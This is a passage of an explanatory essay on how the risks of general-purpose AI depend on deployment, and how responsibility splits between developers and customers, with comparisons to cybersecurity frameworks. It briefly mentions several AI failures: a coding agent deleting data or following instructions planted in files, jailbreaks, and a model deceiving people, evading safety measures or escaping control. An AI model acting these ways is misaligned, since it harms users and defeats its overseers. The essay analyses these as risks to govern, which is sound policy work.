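# How the Risks of General-Purpose AI Depend on Deployment, and Who Should Answer for Them: A Comparison with Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks

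## What general-purpose AI is, who deploys it, and what a risk framework does

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many different tasks, such as summarising a document, writing computer code or generating an image. Most earlier AI systems did one thing, such as filtering spam or playing chess. Makers release general-purpose models without a fixed purpose, and companies, hospitals and public offices then adapt them to their own work. These organisations often do not know how the maker tested the model, and the maker is often unaware of how they use it. As a result, people have long argued over who should look for the dangers of such a system and who should answer for the harm it causes.

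### From developer to affected person

These models are general because of how developers build them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. An algorithm corrects the weights when the network makes mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. In post-training, developers refine the base model with chosen examples and with rewards for the outputs they want. The remaining stages are system integration, deployment, and monitoring with later updates. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars,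 far more than adapting a finished model, so few organisations carry out the early stages.

System integration is the step that turns a model into a product. A model converts an input into an output, while a system combines one or more models with the other parts people need to use them. Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT adds a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Some of the added parts are safeguards, such as a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, so testing the model alone does not test the whole product.

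The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems (European Commission, *Article 3*).

Several parties are usually involved between the training of a model and any harm it does. The developer trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. The customer is an organisation that obtains the model and builds or runs a service with it. The end user operates the finished service, and an affected person is anyone its output or actions can harm. European law divides customers into "downstream providers", which build a model into a system and market that system under their own name, and "deployers", which use a system under their own authority. A start-up that sells a symptom checker is therefore a downstream provider, and the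 clinic that installs it is a deployer. One company can also hold two roles, as OpenAI does when it runs ChatGPT on its own models.

*Appendix A* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States standards agency, lists the people involved in an AI system's life cycle. At the far end of this chain are end users, who range from AI experts to first-time users of a technology, and affected individuals, who "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system." Those who don't interact with it cannot protect themselves by using it carefully.

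### What each side chooses

The developer makes its choices first. It chooses the training data, which are the texts, images and other examples the model learns from, and these largely determine which languages and subjects the model handles well. It trains the model to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. It chooses the default settings, which are the features and behaviour a customer gets without changing anything, such as whether the software asks for approval before running a command. Its access terms state who may obtain the model, for which uses and in what form. Its documentation explains how the model works, which tests it has passed or failed and which uses to avoid.

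The form of access greatly affects how much control a developer keeps over its model. A developer that sells access through an application programming interface, a connection over which customers send requests to the developer's own machines, can watch for abuse and cut a customer off. It gives up that control if it publishes the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

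The customer first decides what task to give the model. It then writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before each conversation and that the end user normally does not see. The customer may also fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged, a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents, such as a clinic's treatment guidelines, and adds them to the question before the model answers. Tools are programs that the model can operate, such as web browsers, databases and a computer's command line, and they allow its outputs to become actions. In human review, a person checks outputs and can correct or stop them. The user group is everyone the customer allows to use the service, which may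 be limited to trained nurses or open to anyone with a telephone.

Deployment context means the circumstances in which a model runs: its task and settings, its connected tools and data, its users, its oversight and its social surroundings. The customer controls much of this but not all, since a hospital, for example, does not choose how much its patients trust a computer.

The two sets of choices are hard to separate. Both developers and customers can fine-tune a model or install a filter, and customers choose their safeguards partly based on the developer's documentation. Each side also lacks knowledge that the other has. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) warns that customers may not recognise that their uses carry different risks from those the developer saw, and that developers may not be open about how they measured risk. *Regulating AI Agents*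 (2026) observes that providers of the most powerful models typically cannot see the harms that arise in particular deployments.

### One model in three services

Suppose that a developer sells access to a single model to three customers.

The first is a health company, which offers the model to patients as a symptom checker. The end user is usually also the affected person, although a parent may ask about a baby. If a woman describes her chest pain, a falsely reassuring answer may keep her at home. Overcautious answers also do harm, by sending healthy people to crowded emergency rooms. The risk depends heavily on whether the system prompt instructs the model to ask about age and medication and to tell patients with certain symptoms to call an ambulance immediately. It also depends on whether the retrieved documents contain current clinical guidance, whether a nurse reads the answers, and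 who the users are. Bengio and colleagues report that performance tends to fall in languages other than English, so a checker that works well in one district may fail patients in the next who use another language. That weakness starts in the developer's training data, but the health company decided to open the service to those patients.

An employer uses the same model to score job applications. The end user is a recruiter, but the people most at risk are applicants, who never use the system and may never learn that it exists. A qualified applicant can be denied an interview because of a foreign diploma or a career gap for childcare. Refusals offer little protection because a request to rate a résumé looks harmless. If the employer fine-tunes the model on ten years of its own hiring decisions, the model can learn any prejudice in those decisions. The system prompt determines what counts as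 merit. Human review will not catch wrongful rejections if the recruiter reads only the twenty highest-scoring applications. The developer is mainly responsible for the training data, which may also contain prejudices, and for documenting what the employer should test for.

The third customer, a software company, uses the model as a coding agent with access to its servers. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through repeated steps, using tools. When a programmer asks for a repair, the agent runs commands until the repair succeeds or fails. Along the way it can delete a database or publish a password, harming the company, its clients and strangers whose records are on the servers. The permissions on the tools probably matter more than any wording in the system prompt. An agent that can only read files, or that works on a copy of the server, can do far less damage than the same model on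 the live machine. The developer plays a large part in this case too, because it trains the model to use tools and decides whether irreversible commands require approval by default. Outsiders may also plant instructions in a file, hoping the agent will follow them. Whether it does depends on both the developer's training and which files the customer lets the agent open.

### Risk and the frameworks for managing it

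NIST defines risk as a composite of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. The AI Act defines it in nearly the same way, as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Neither definition gives a formula, though the simplest is to multiply probability by severity.

Deployment affects both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Suppose a model produces a seriously wrong output once in every thousand uses, and each service built on it runs ten thousand times a day. The symptom checker gives ten dangerous answers daily. If a nurse reads every answer and catches nine errors in ten, one reaches a patient, so the customer has cut the likelihood of harm tenfold without changing the model. For the coding agent, deployment mainly changes the severity. Ten bad commands on a copy of the server waste a programmer's afternoon, while a single one on the live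 server may erase every client's records. In practice, nobody knows such figures beforehand. NIST cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and in the world.

A risk-management framework is a set of steps or outcomes that an organisation uses to find, measure, reduce and assign risks. NIST has written frameworks for cybersecurity, privacy and AI. The AI framework groups the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. A clinic that applied it to the symptom checker would, roughly, put named people in charge, describe the patients and the setting, test the service for errors, and then repair, restrict or withdraw it.

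NIST's framework is voluntary guidance, so an organisation that ignores it breaks no law. A certifiable standard goes further by setting requirements that an outside auditor can check an organisation against. The reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, as the "certifiable complement" to NIST's text. Certification shows that an organisation has a process in place, but not that its résumé screener is fair. Binding law, such as the AI Act, imposes duties whether or not an organisation has agreed to them. These categories can overlap, for instance when a customer's contract requires a supplier to follow a voluntary framework.

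A framework also leaves some large questions open. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, which it considers highly dependent on the application, and a voluntary document cannot determine who compensates an injured patient. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most AI-specific risk-management standards predate the most advanced general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. A developer usually knows a narrow system's task in advance, but may have to assess the risks of a general-purpose model before any customer has chosen a task for it.

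American documents from late 2026 use a different name for the technology. On 29 September, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, though existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The order gives SI the statutory definition of AI, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so an ordinary spam filter would seem to qualify. The industry, however, typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. NIST now uses SI, but inconsistently. Its *Cyber SI Profile* page, about applying its Cybersecurity Framework to the technology, links to a draft that still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

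### A claim in two parts

The three services lend support to the claim that AI risk depends on deployment more than cybersecurity or privacy risk does, and that AI therefore needs a different division of responsibility. Microsoft made an early form of this claim in comments it sent to NIST while the agency was planning its AI framework. It wanted the framework to be consistent with those for cybersecurity and privacy, but also to account for the different roles of the actors along the AI supply chain and for the "sociotechnical" nature of AI, meaning that its effects arise from people and technology together. Amazon Web Services took a different view of the draft in 2022 and proposed adding a sentence stating that managing AI risk is "not unlike managing risk for other types of technology". NIST's published text describes AI risks as "in many ways unique". Both companies sell computing services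 to other businesses, so they had a commercial interest in how duties were divided.

The first part of the claim is about degree, and the running example alone is not enough to establish it. Cybersecurity and privacy risks also depend on deployment: a software flaw is worse on a hospital's server than on a hobbyist's, and a list of home addresses is more dangerous if a stalker has it than if a postman does. For the claim to hold, deployment would have to change AI risk by more, or in some other way.

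The second part follows from the first only with a further premise about what makes someone responsible. One candidate is control. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 specialists, argued that responsibility for privacy "should track control over exposure" and so rests first with the customer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge and its capacity to prevent harm, and on those grounds would assign developers some responsibility while leaving the regulated user primarily responsible. The answer may also vary with the kind of harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) finds that the cybersecurity model is largely sufficient for high-risk applications, but that responsibility becomes more complex where a general-purpose model endangers society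 at large. NIST has not settled the matter. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

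## Theory of whether risk belongs to the model or to its use

The symptom checker, the résumé screener and the coding agent run on one model but carry very different risks. One explanation is that the model contains a certain amount of danger, which each setting releases or holds back. Another is that calling a model dangerous means little without specifying the setting. A developer can look for the danger and reduce it before release if it lies in the model, but other people have to do part of that work if it depends on the use.

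### The argument that safety is not a model property

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended the second view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, it is meaningless to ask whether an AI model is safe without specifying a context. They were criticising the field for treating safety as something a model has or lacks. Companies were investing in red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and policymakers were looking for an amount of training computation above which models become dangerous.

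The argument is that a model may lack the information to judge a request, because whether the request is harmful often depends on facts outside it, and the person making the request decides which of those facts the model receives. A malicious person can leave out the ones that would reveal the purpose. Better training might put an end to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its own rules, but it cannot supply facts that the model never receives.

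Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, but the text may be only a reminder about a project deadline. The harmful part is the link or attachment, which the person requesting the email doesn't need to show the model. A developer could reliably prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

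Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biological weapons. They argue that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the harder steps for a would-be bioterrorist are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them and spreading the result. Most questions such a person would ask are about synthetic biology in general. In their third case, disinformation, even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help a propagandist, who can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

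They allow exceptions for outputs that are harmful however they are used, namely AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. Their list at first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but they removed these after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. To prevent such images, a developer must block all intimate imagery. Many developers accept that restriction, but few would accept a model that refuses to write emails. The correction appears only in a footnote, but it implies that the case for refusal depends on how much harmless use would be lost, as well as on what information the model lacks.

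The essay is mainly about misuse. It says its argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, and it excludes people's reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where it says studying the model itself makes sense. The argument is therefore least useful for the symptom checker, whose main danger is giving a wrong answer to an honest question.

They recommend putting most defences against misuse outside the model. Email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, for example, stop phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. They also recommend judging the release of a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. In 2024 they found that, by this measure, open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of intimate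 images without consent.

A defence outside the model can still be the developer's job. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can review hundreds of requests from one account and use a real attack as evidence of the account holder's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than judging requests one at a time, and would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Even if they are right that safety depends on how a model is used, that does not by itself show that customers should answer for it.

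### O'Keefe's reply, and two test cases

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He accepts a number of their points but rejects the general rule. He considers safety a model property when it makes sense to intervene at the level of the model, which he thinks is sometimes the case. At other times he thinks it is better to intervene in the system or the deployment context, and that choosing between them takes skill.

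This reply addresses a somewhat different question, since Narayanan and Kapoor ask what one must know to call something safe, while O'Keefe asks where a safeguard does the most good. Both can be right. The safety of a car journey depends on the road, the weather and the driver, but it is still worth fitting better brakes at the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that red teaming and safety training are not useless. How often the model is the right place to act remains in dispute and has to be settled case by case.

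The first case is a request for a friendly email reminding a named accountant to open an attached invoice. The email could be used for phishing, but a rule against such emails would block every business that sends invoices. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes supplying some of the missing context by verifying users' identities and giving only verified users outputs that could be used for good or harm. This would help little with email, because almost everyone has a legitimate reason to write one, so the phishing case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

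Suppose that a model can guide an untrained person through every laboratory step of growing a dangerous pathogen, including working out why a culture has died. Their point about general questions is still an objection to a filter that looks for suspicious words, but it is a weaker objection to withholding the capability or limiting it to verified laboratories, since far fewer people need expert help with dangerous pathogens than with email. The customer also offers no protection if the attacker is the customer, or runs a downloaded copy with no one watching. O'Keefe's position is stronger here, as long as the capability is still scarce. Once several freely available models have it, restricting one more achieves little.

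In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan similarly doubt that restricting access to advanced systems can help for long, because open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. They accept that restrictions might help in the short run, and that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But they would rather spend the effort on resilience, which for biological attacks includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used none. They also require many separate bodies to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the United States government has been poor at organising that.

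### Choosing where to intervene

O'Keefe's reply calls for skill in placing safeguards, and the Knight Institute essay *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, by Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang, offers a method. They distinguish a harm, a bad effect that has occurred, from a hazard, the possibility of a future one. They argue that AI governance tends to start from a hazard in one component, typically a model's capability, and work forward to the damage it might do. They would start from the harm, map the people, organisations and machines that together produce it, and only then decide where to act.

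Their example is Hurricane Katrina. After the levees around New Orleans broke in 2005, the response concentrated on the levees and included a $14.5 billion flood control system. But broken levees, depleted public services and other failing infrastructure together caused the storm's nearly 1,400 deaths, and stronger levees address only the first of these causes. Similarly, each company in an AI supply chain can reduce the hazards in its own component without much reducing the harm people suffer.

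The paper applies the method to image-based sexual abuse, which has at least three possible points of intervention. First, training data may contain real images of abuse. The firms that compile datasets are arguably better placed than model developers to remove these images, because they choose the sources and one clean dataset serves every model that uses it. Second, a model may generate a fake intimate image of a real woman. Because the image itself is the harm, the model's developer is well placed to test for such outputs and filter them out. Third, people circulate both real and fake images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 American law, requires platforms to remove them when a victim gives notice, and some payment companies have promised to help cut off money to businesses that produce or publish them.

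At each site, Mulligan and colleagues ask who has the necessary expertise and operational capacity, and who is independent and represents the people affected. Developers often have the expertise and capacity but are not independent and do not represent those people. Charities that work with victims, for example, are better able than developers to say which images count as abuse. By the same reasoning, a customer should assess the harms that its own use could cause rather than every risk of AI, and both customers and developers should have to bring in outsiders.

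The method allows for work on the model or its data, and Mulligan and colleagues cite research suggesting that filtering the training data of open-weight models may be highly effective against certain harms. The method's weakness is that it needs a harm to start from. Image-based abuse has known victims, and laws and charities already address it. When nobody has yet misused a new capability, someone has to imagine the harm first by reasoning forward from the capability, which is the habit the essay criticises.

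### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares their methods with those of AI developers. It defines downstream safety as assessing a system in its context of use, and upstream safety as assessing a general-purpose model before that context is fixed.

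The same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

A downstream analysis begins with a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. Engineers trace the hazard back to the faults that could cause it, alone or together, and also work forward from the known ways each component can fail. They then add backup parts so that no single failure can produce the hazard. The result is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for one application in one defined environment.

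Upstream work begins with what a model can do. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. McDermid and colleagues consider the closest equivalent to these abilities in safety engineering to be a "particular risk", rather than a hazard or a failure. An example is an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together, defeating several protections that the designers had counted on separately. The comparison gives the upstream view a precedent in safety engineering, since engineers do not rely on the analysis of any single part to cover such events.

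The two traditions also tolerate different failure rates. Downstream targets may be as low as one unsafe failure in a million operations, whereas jailbreak attempts on AI models have succeeded at rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues do not call such rates unacceptable in themselves, because acceptability depends on how the model is used. For example, a jailbroken homework helper may produce nothing more harmful than a rude poem.

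A developer would probably struggle to avoid this difficulty by assessing its model for every possible use. A car industry standard allows manufacturers to assess a part separately from the vehicle. One of the three authors advised on an electric motor that could be fitted to each wheel, to the rear axle only, or in other arrangements, and covering all the possibilities was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model would be harder still to cover, because its uses are not limited in the way that a motor's positions in a car are.

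McDermid and colleagues therefore want companies that build products with a model to use the developer's findings in their own risk analysis. A developer may know that its model performs worse when conditions differ from its training data. The maker of a self-driving car can then ask specifically whether differences between French and German road signs would lead the car onto an unsafe path. The developer could not answer that question, but the car maker might not think to ask it without the developer's finding. McDermid and colleagues also warn of common-mode failures, in which two parts fail in the same way at the same time. If a customer uses one model to guard against another's failures, and both were built from the same training data, they may have the same weaknesses.

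Several 2026 works reach similar conclusions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) holds that one cannot assess an AI system's safety apart from its surroundings, and notes that the system owner may have no control over a supplier's updates to the model. *AI Safety* (2026) divides failures into those of the model and those of the system around it, but uses these labels to show where a failure mainly lies, not to identify its only cause. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) takes the strictest position, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in treating safety as a property of whole systems. On that definition, developers' frameworks provide security rather than safety, because they measure a model's abilities and how tightly the developer contains them. The paper grants that containment can still lower real-world risk.

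### Capability without an intended use

*Catastrophic Liability* takes the opposing view that some general-purpose models threaten society through their underlying capabilities, regardless of their intended use. Kierans and colleagues rely on a distinction in the European AI Act between high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use, and models with systemic risk, which it identifies mainly by their capabilities. A résumé screener is a high-risk system, but the model it runs on may also pose systemic risk. That model may become dangerous during training if it learns to deceive people or get around safety measures. Even if no customer ever used it, it could then escape its developer's control, or a thief could steal it and use it to speed up work on weapons.

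This shows that intended use is too narrow a basis for judging risk, but context still matters. A model in training still runs on particular machines, with certain permissions and certain people watching. Even a claim about what a model cannot do depends on what it is connected to. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims. The reviewers could not tell whether "model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails, or which teams would use it inside the company and under what oversight.

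The capability argument is stronger as a claim about who is responsible. During training and internal use, the developer sets the context, so the developer could be responsible for the risk even if it depended entirely on context.

In August 2021, while NIST was planning its AI framework, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, sent it comments that raised a related objection. In *Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) warned that assessing only a system's intended uses could miss other foreseeable uses and misuses, and that this problem would grow as systems became more general. Their example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that performed some tasks as well as systems specially adapted to them. They also noticed an inconsistency in NIST's request for comments, which mentioned misuse and secondary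 uses in one place and only "intended use cases or scenarios" in another.

Barrett and colleagues' remedy was an "assessment of generality", a measure of how widely people could apply a system. Ideally it would be quick and cheap for the many narrow systems and would pick out the few general ones, which would then receive a deeper assessment covering more uses over a longer time horizon. The concern persists in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), which lists generality and adaptability among the reasons why generative AI is a poor target for regulation. Much of the search for other people's misuses would seem to fall to the developer, since a customer usually knows only its own use, though Barrett and colleagues did not say in this comment that developers should do all of it.

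### Expected harm as a sum over contexts

A formula for expected harm, the average harm over many sessions, makes these positions easier to compare:

**H(d, k) = Σ P(c) × P(harm | c, d, k) × S(c)**

The letter d stands for the developer's choices, k for the customer's, and c for a context, which covers the remaining circumstances, such as who is asking and what is at stake. P(c) is the probability that a session takes place in that context. The middle term is the probability of harm in such a session, given both parties' choices, and S(c) is the severity of the harm. The sign Σ means adding up the products for all contexts.

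Suppose nine in ten sessions with the symptom checker concern minor complaints and one in ten concerns an emergency. Without safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.1 per cent for minor complaints and 3.1 per cent for emergencies. If every harmful answer counts as one unit of severity, 10,000 sessions produce 9 harms from minor complaints and 31 from emergencies, or 40 in all. If emergencies rise to three in ten sessions, perhaps because the only nearby clinic has closed, the total becomes 7 plus 93, or 100, although neither the developer nor the health company has changed anything.

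Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in effect, that the model determines only part of this calculation. The Berkeley warning is that an assessor who considers only intended uses leaves terms out of the sum. Those who worry about capability are concerned with contexts where P(c) is tiny but S(c) is enormous, so one rare context may outweigh all the ordinary ones.

A developer's choices affect the risk in all its customers' services, while a customer's choices affect only its own service. One improvement by the developer can therefore reduce harm in thousands of services. But a safeguard that works the same way in every context can also do harm across many of them, because a refusal that prevents harm in one context may withhold useful medical advice in another.

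These factors are harder to separate in practice. Access rules change who uses a service, which changes P(c). Choices about use can also affect severity, as when a customer lets the coding agent work on a live server instead of a copy, though the two setups can be treated as separate contexts. Reliable numbers are scarce, although *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that, on a set of radiology questions, deployment conditions explained more of the variation in high-risk errors than the model family did.

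### Dividing the credit between two safeguards

When both parties can reduce the same harm, it is hard to say how much of the reduction to credit to each. Suppose the developer can train the symptom checker's model to recognise emergencies, and the health company can have a nurse review the answers. The invented figures below give the harms per 10,000 sessions.

| | No customer safeguard | Customer safeguard |
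|---|---|---|
| **No developer safeguard** | 40 | 8 |
| **Developer safeguard** | 10 | 1 |

On its own, the developer's safeguard removes 30 of the 40 harms and the customer's removes 32. These add up to 62, more than the total number of harms, but the two safeguards together remove only 39. The difference of 23 between 62 and 39 comes from overlap. In the simplest reading, either safeguard alone would have prevented 23 of the harms, only the developer's would have prevented 7, only the customer's would have prevented 9, and 1 happens regardless.

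No measurement can show which party prevented those 23. If the developer acts first, it gets credit for 30 and the customer for the remaining 9. If the customer acts first, it gets credit for 32 and the developer for 7. Both divisions fit the same four numbers, so the causal shares are not unique. Getting a single answer requires a rule for dividing the overlap.

The Shapley value is one such rule. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), economists designed it to fairly divide a surplus that several producers had created together. It averages each party's added contribution over every possible order in which the parties can be added. The developer's share is (30 + 7) ÷ 2 = 18.5 and the customer's is (32 + 9) ÷ 2 = 20.5, for a total of 39. With two parties, this is the same as splitting the overlap of 23 equally.

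| Rule | Developer | Customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard on its own | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| Developer first | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Customer first | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Each safeguard added last | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Shapley value | 18.5 | 20.5 | 39 |

An equal split of the overlap is attractive because it does not depend on who acted first. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide blame within a group. They cite earlier work that applied it to court cases in which each wrongdoer's damage depended on what others had already done. They also mention the philosopher D. E. Cooper's view that one cannot always divide a group's moral responsibility among its members.

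Other rules divide responsibility differently. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and blame*, base it on when a person's action becomes critical to the outcome. In one of their examples, this makes two people who dumped different amounts equally responsible, though they acknowledge an intuition that the one who dumped 900 pounds deserves more responsibility. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) starts from an injury that has already happened and first sets aside a background share, which is the risk with neither factor present divided by the risk with both. If each missing safeguard counts as a risk factor, that share is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. The other 97.5 per cent is attributed to the two omissions together, and the paper needs further assumptions to divide it between them.

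Even under a fixed rule, a party's share depends on what the other party does. Suppose the health company replaces the nurse with a filter built on the developer's own model. The filter alone still reduces the harms to 8, but it misses many of the same emergencies as the model, so the two safeguards together leave 6 harms instead of 1. The Shapley shares fall to 16 for the developer and 18 for the customer. The developer's share drops by 2.5 even though its own safeguard works as before.

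## Cybersecurity frameworks: what they count as risk and whom they charge

Cybersecurity specialists have long divided the work of preventing harm between suppliers and customers, because most organisations run software that others wrote. They have standard definitions of loss and common scales for rating flaws, and cloud companies publish tables listing what the provider and the customer must each do. The better these methods already account for deployment context, the weaker the case that AI needs a different division of responsibility.

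### What counts as a loss, and who must prevent it

Security standards protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Information loses integrity when someone modifies or destroys it without authority, and it loses availability when something disrupts access to it. A stranger who reads a patient's file in the symptom checker's database breaches confidentiality. If he changes the allergies recorded there, the file loses integrity, and if he floods the server with traffic until patients cannot log in, the service loses availability.

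NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in 2024, is voluntary guidance on preventing such losses and recovering from them. It has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. At the software company that gives a coding agent access to its servers, the directors decide under Govern how much risk to accept and who holds which role. Under Identify, staff list the company's machines and data and look for weaknesses. Protect covers limiting access, training staff and securing data, and Detect covers watching for signs of an attack. The company contains and reports an attack under Respond and restores its systems under Recover.

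Each organisation applies all six of the framework's functions to itself, and the framework has no table dividing these tasks between supplier and customer. NIST places supply chain risk under Govern, so the software company should agree with its suppliers, usually by contract, on who handles which security duties. The framework therefore puts the first duty on whoever runs the system and leaves that organisation to negotiate with the others.

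### Ratings that change with the setting

Security risk depends on context. Two widely used rating methods can give the same system or flaw different ratings in different settings.

Under FIPS 199, a federal agency rates a system by how much harm would follow from losing each of three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The agency considers harm to its operations, its assets and individuals. It must apply these definitions "within the context of each organization and the overall national interest", according to Clayton State University's guide to the standard.

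One of the standard's examples is a power plant whose control system holds both sensor readings and routine administrative records. Disclosure of the readings would do no harm, but false or missing readings could be catastrophic, so the readings rate high for integrity and availability. The administrative records rate low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system takes the higher rating for each property, which gives low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a breach could show an outsider how the system works. The same software in a school's boiler room would probably receive lower ratings. These ratings cover only the severity of possible harm, and NIST tells agencies to combine them with information about threats and vulnerabilities to assess risk.

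The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates individual software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security incident teams, maintains it. Suppliers or specialist analysts usually set the base metrics, which describe the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, and assume a reasonable worst case. The organisation that runs the software sets the environmental metrics, which describe its own setting, because it knows what the software protects.

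FIRST's worked examples for version 3.1 include Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that became public in 2014. Anyone on the internet could use it to read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords. It did not let an attacker alter data or stop the service. For a flaw of this kind, the formula in the specification reduces to:

**Score = 6.42 × 0.56 × R + 8.22 × V × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85**

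The first term measures impact, and 0.56 is the value for a high loss of confidentiality. R is 1.5 if confidentiality matters a great deal to the organisation, 0.5 if it matters little, and 1 otherwise. The second term measures how easy the flaw is to exploit. V is 0.85 if the attacker can be anywhere on the internet and 0.62 if the attacker must be on the same local network. The last three numbers are the values for an attack that is simple, needs no account and needs no help from a user. FIRST rounds the result up to one decimal place. Its base score for Heartbleed is 7.5, and the other rows below apply the same formula to invented settings.

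| Setting | R | V | Impact + exploitability | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base score, no setting specified | 1 | 0.85 | 3.60 + 3.89 | 7.5 | High |
| Clinic's patient portal | 1.5 | 0.85 | 5.39 + 3.89 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Hobbyist's public photo page | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.80 + 3.89 | 5.7 | Medium |
| The same page on a home network only | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.80 + 2.84 | 4.7 | Medium |

Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, replaces this formula with a lookup table based on expert judgement but keeps the environmental metrics. FIRST cautions that the score measures severity and is not a complete measure of risk.

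Security risk depends on context too, but AI may still differ in a narrower way. In CVSS, analysts give a base score to an identified flaw, which the software's maker can usually repair for everyone, and each customer adjusts that score by answering a short list of questions. A model that rates job applicants has no obvious equivalent of a base score, because how often it wrongly rejects someone depends on the employer's system prompt, the vacancy and who applies, and people may disagree about which rejections were wrong.

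### The shared responsibility model in cloud computing

Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computing to customers, each publish a shared responsibility model, a table that divides security tasks between provider and customer. Amazon summarizes its model by saying that it handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. Microsoft's version varies with what the customer rents, roughly as follows.

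| Layer | Bare virtual machine | Platform for running programs | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, devices and user accounts | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Identity systems | Customer | Shared | Shared |
| Application | Customer | Shared | Provider |
| Network controls | Customer | Shared | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Machines, cables and building | Provider | Provider | Provider |

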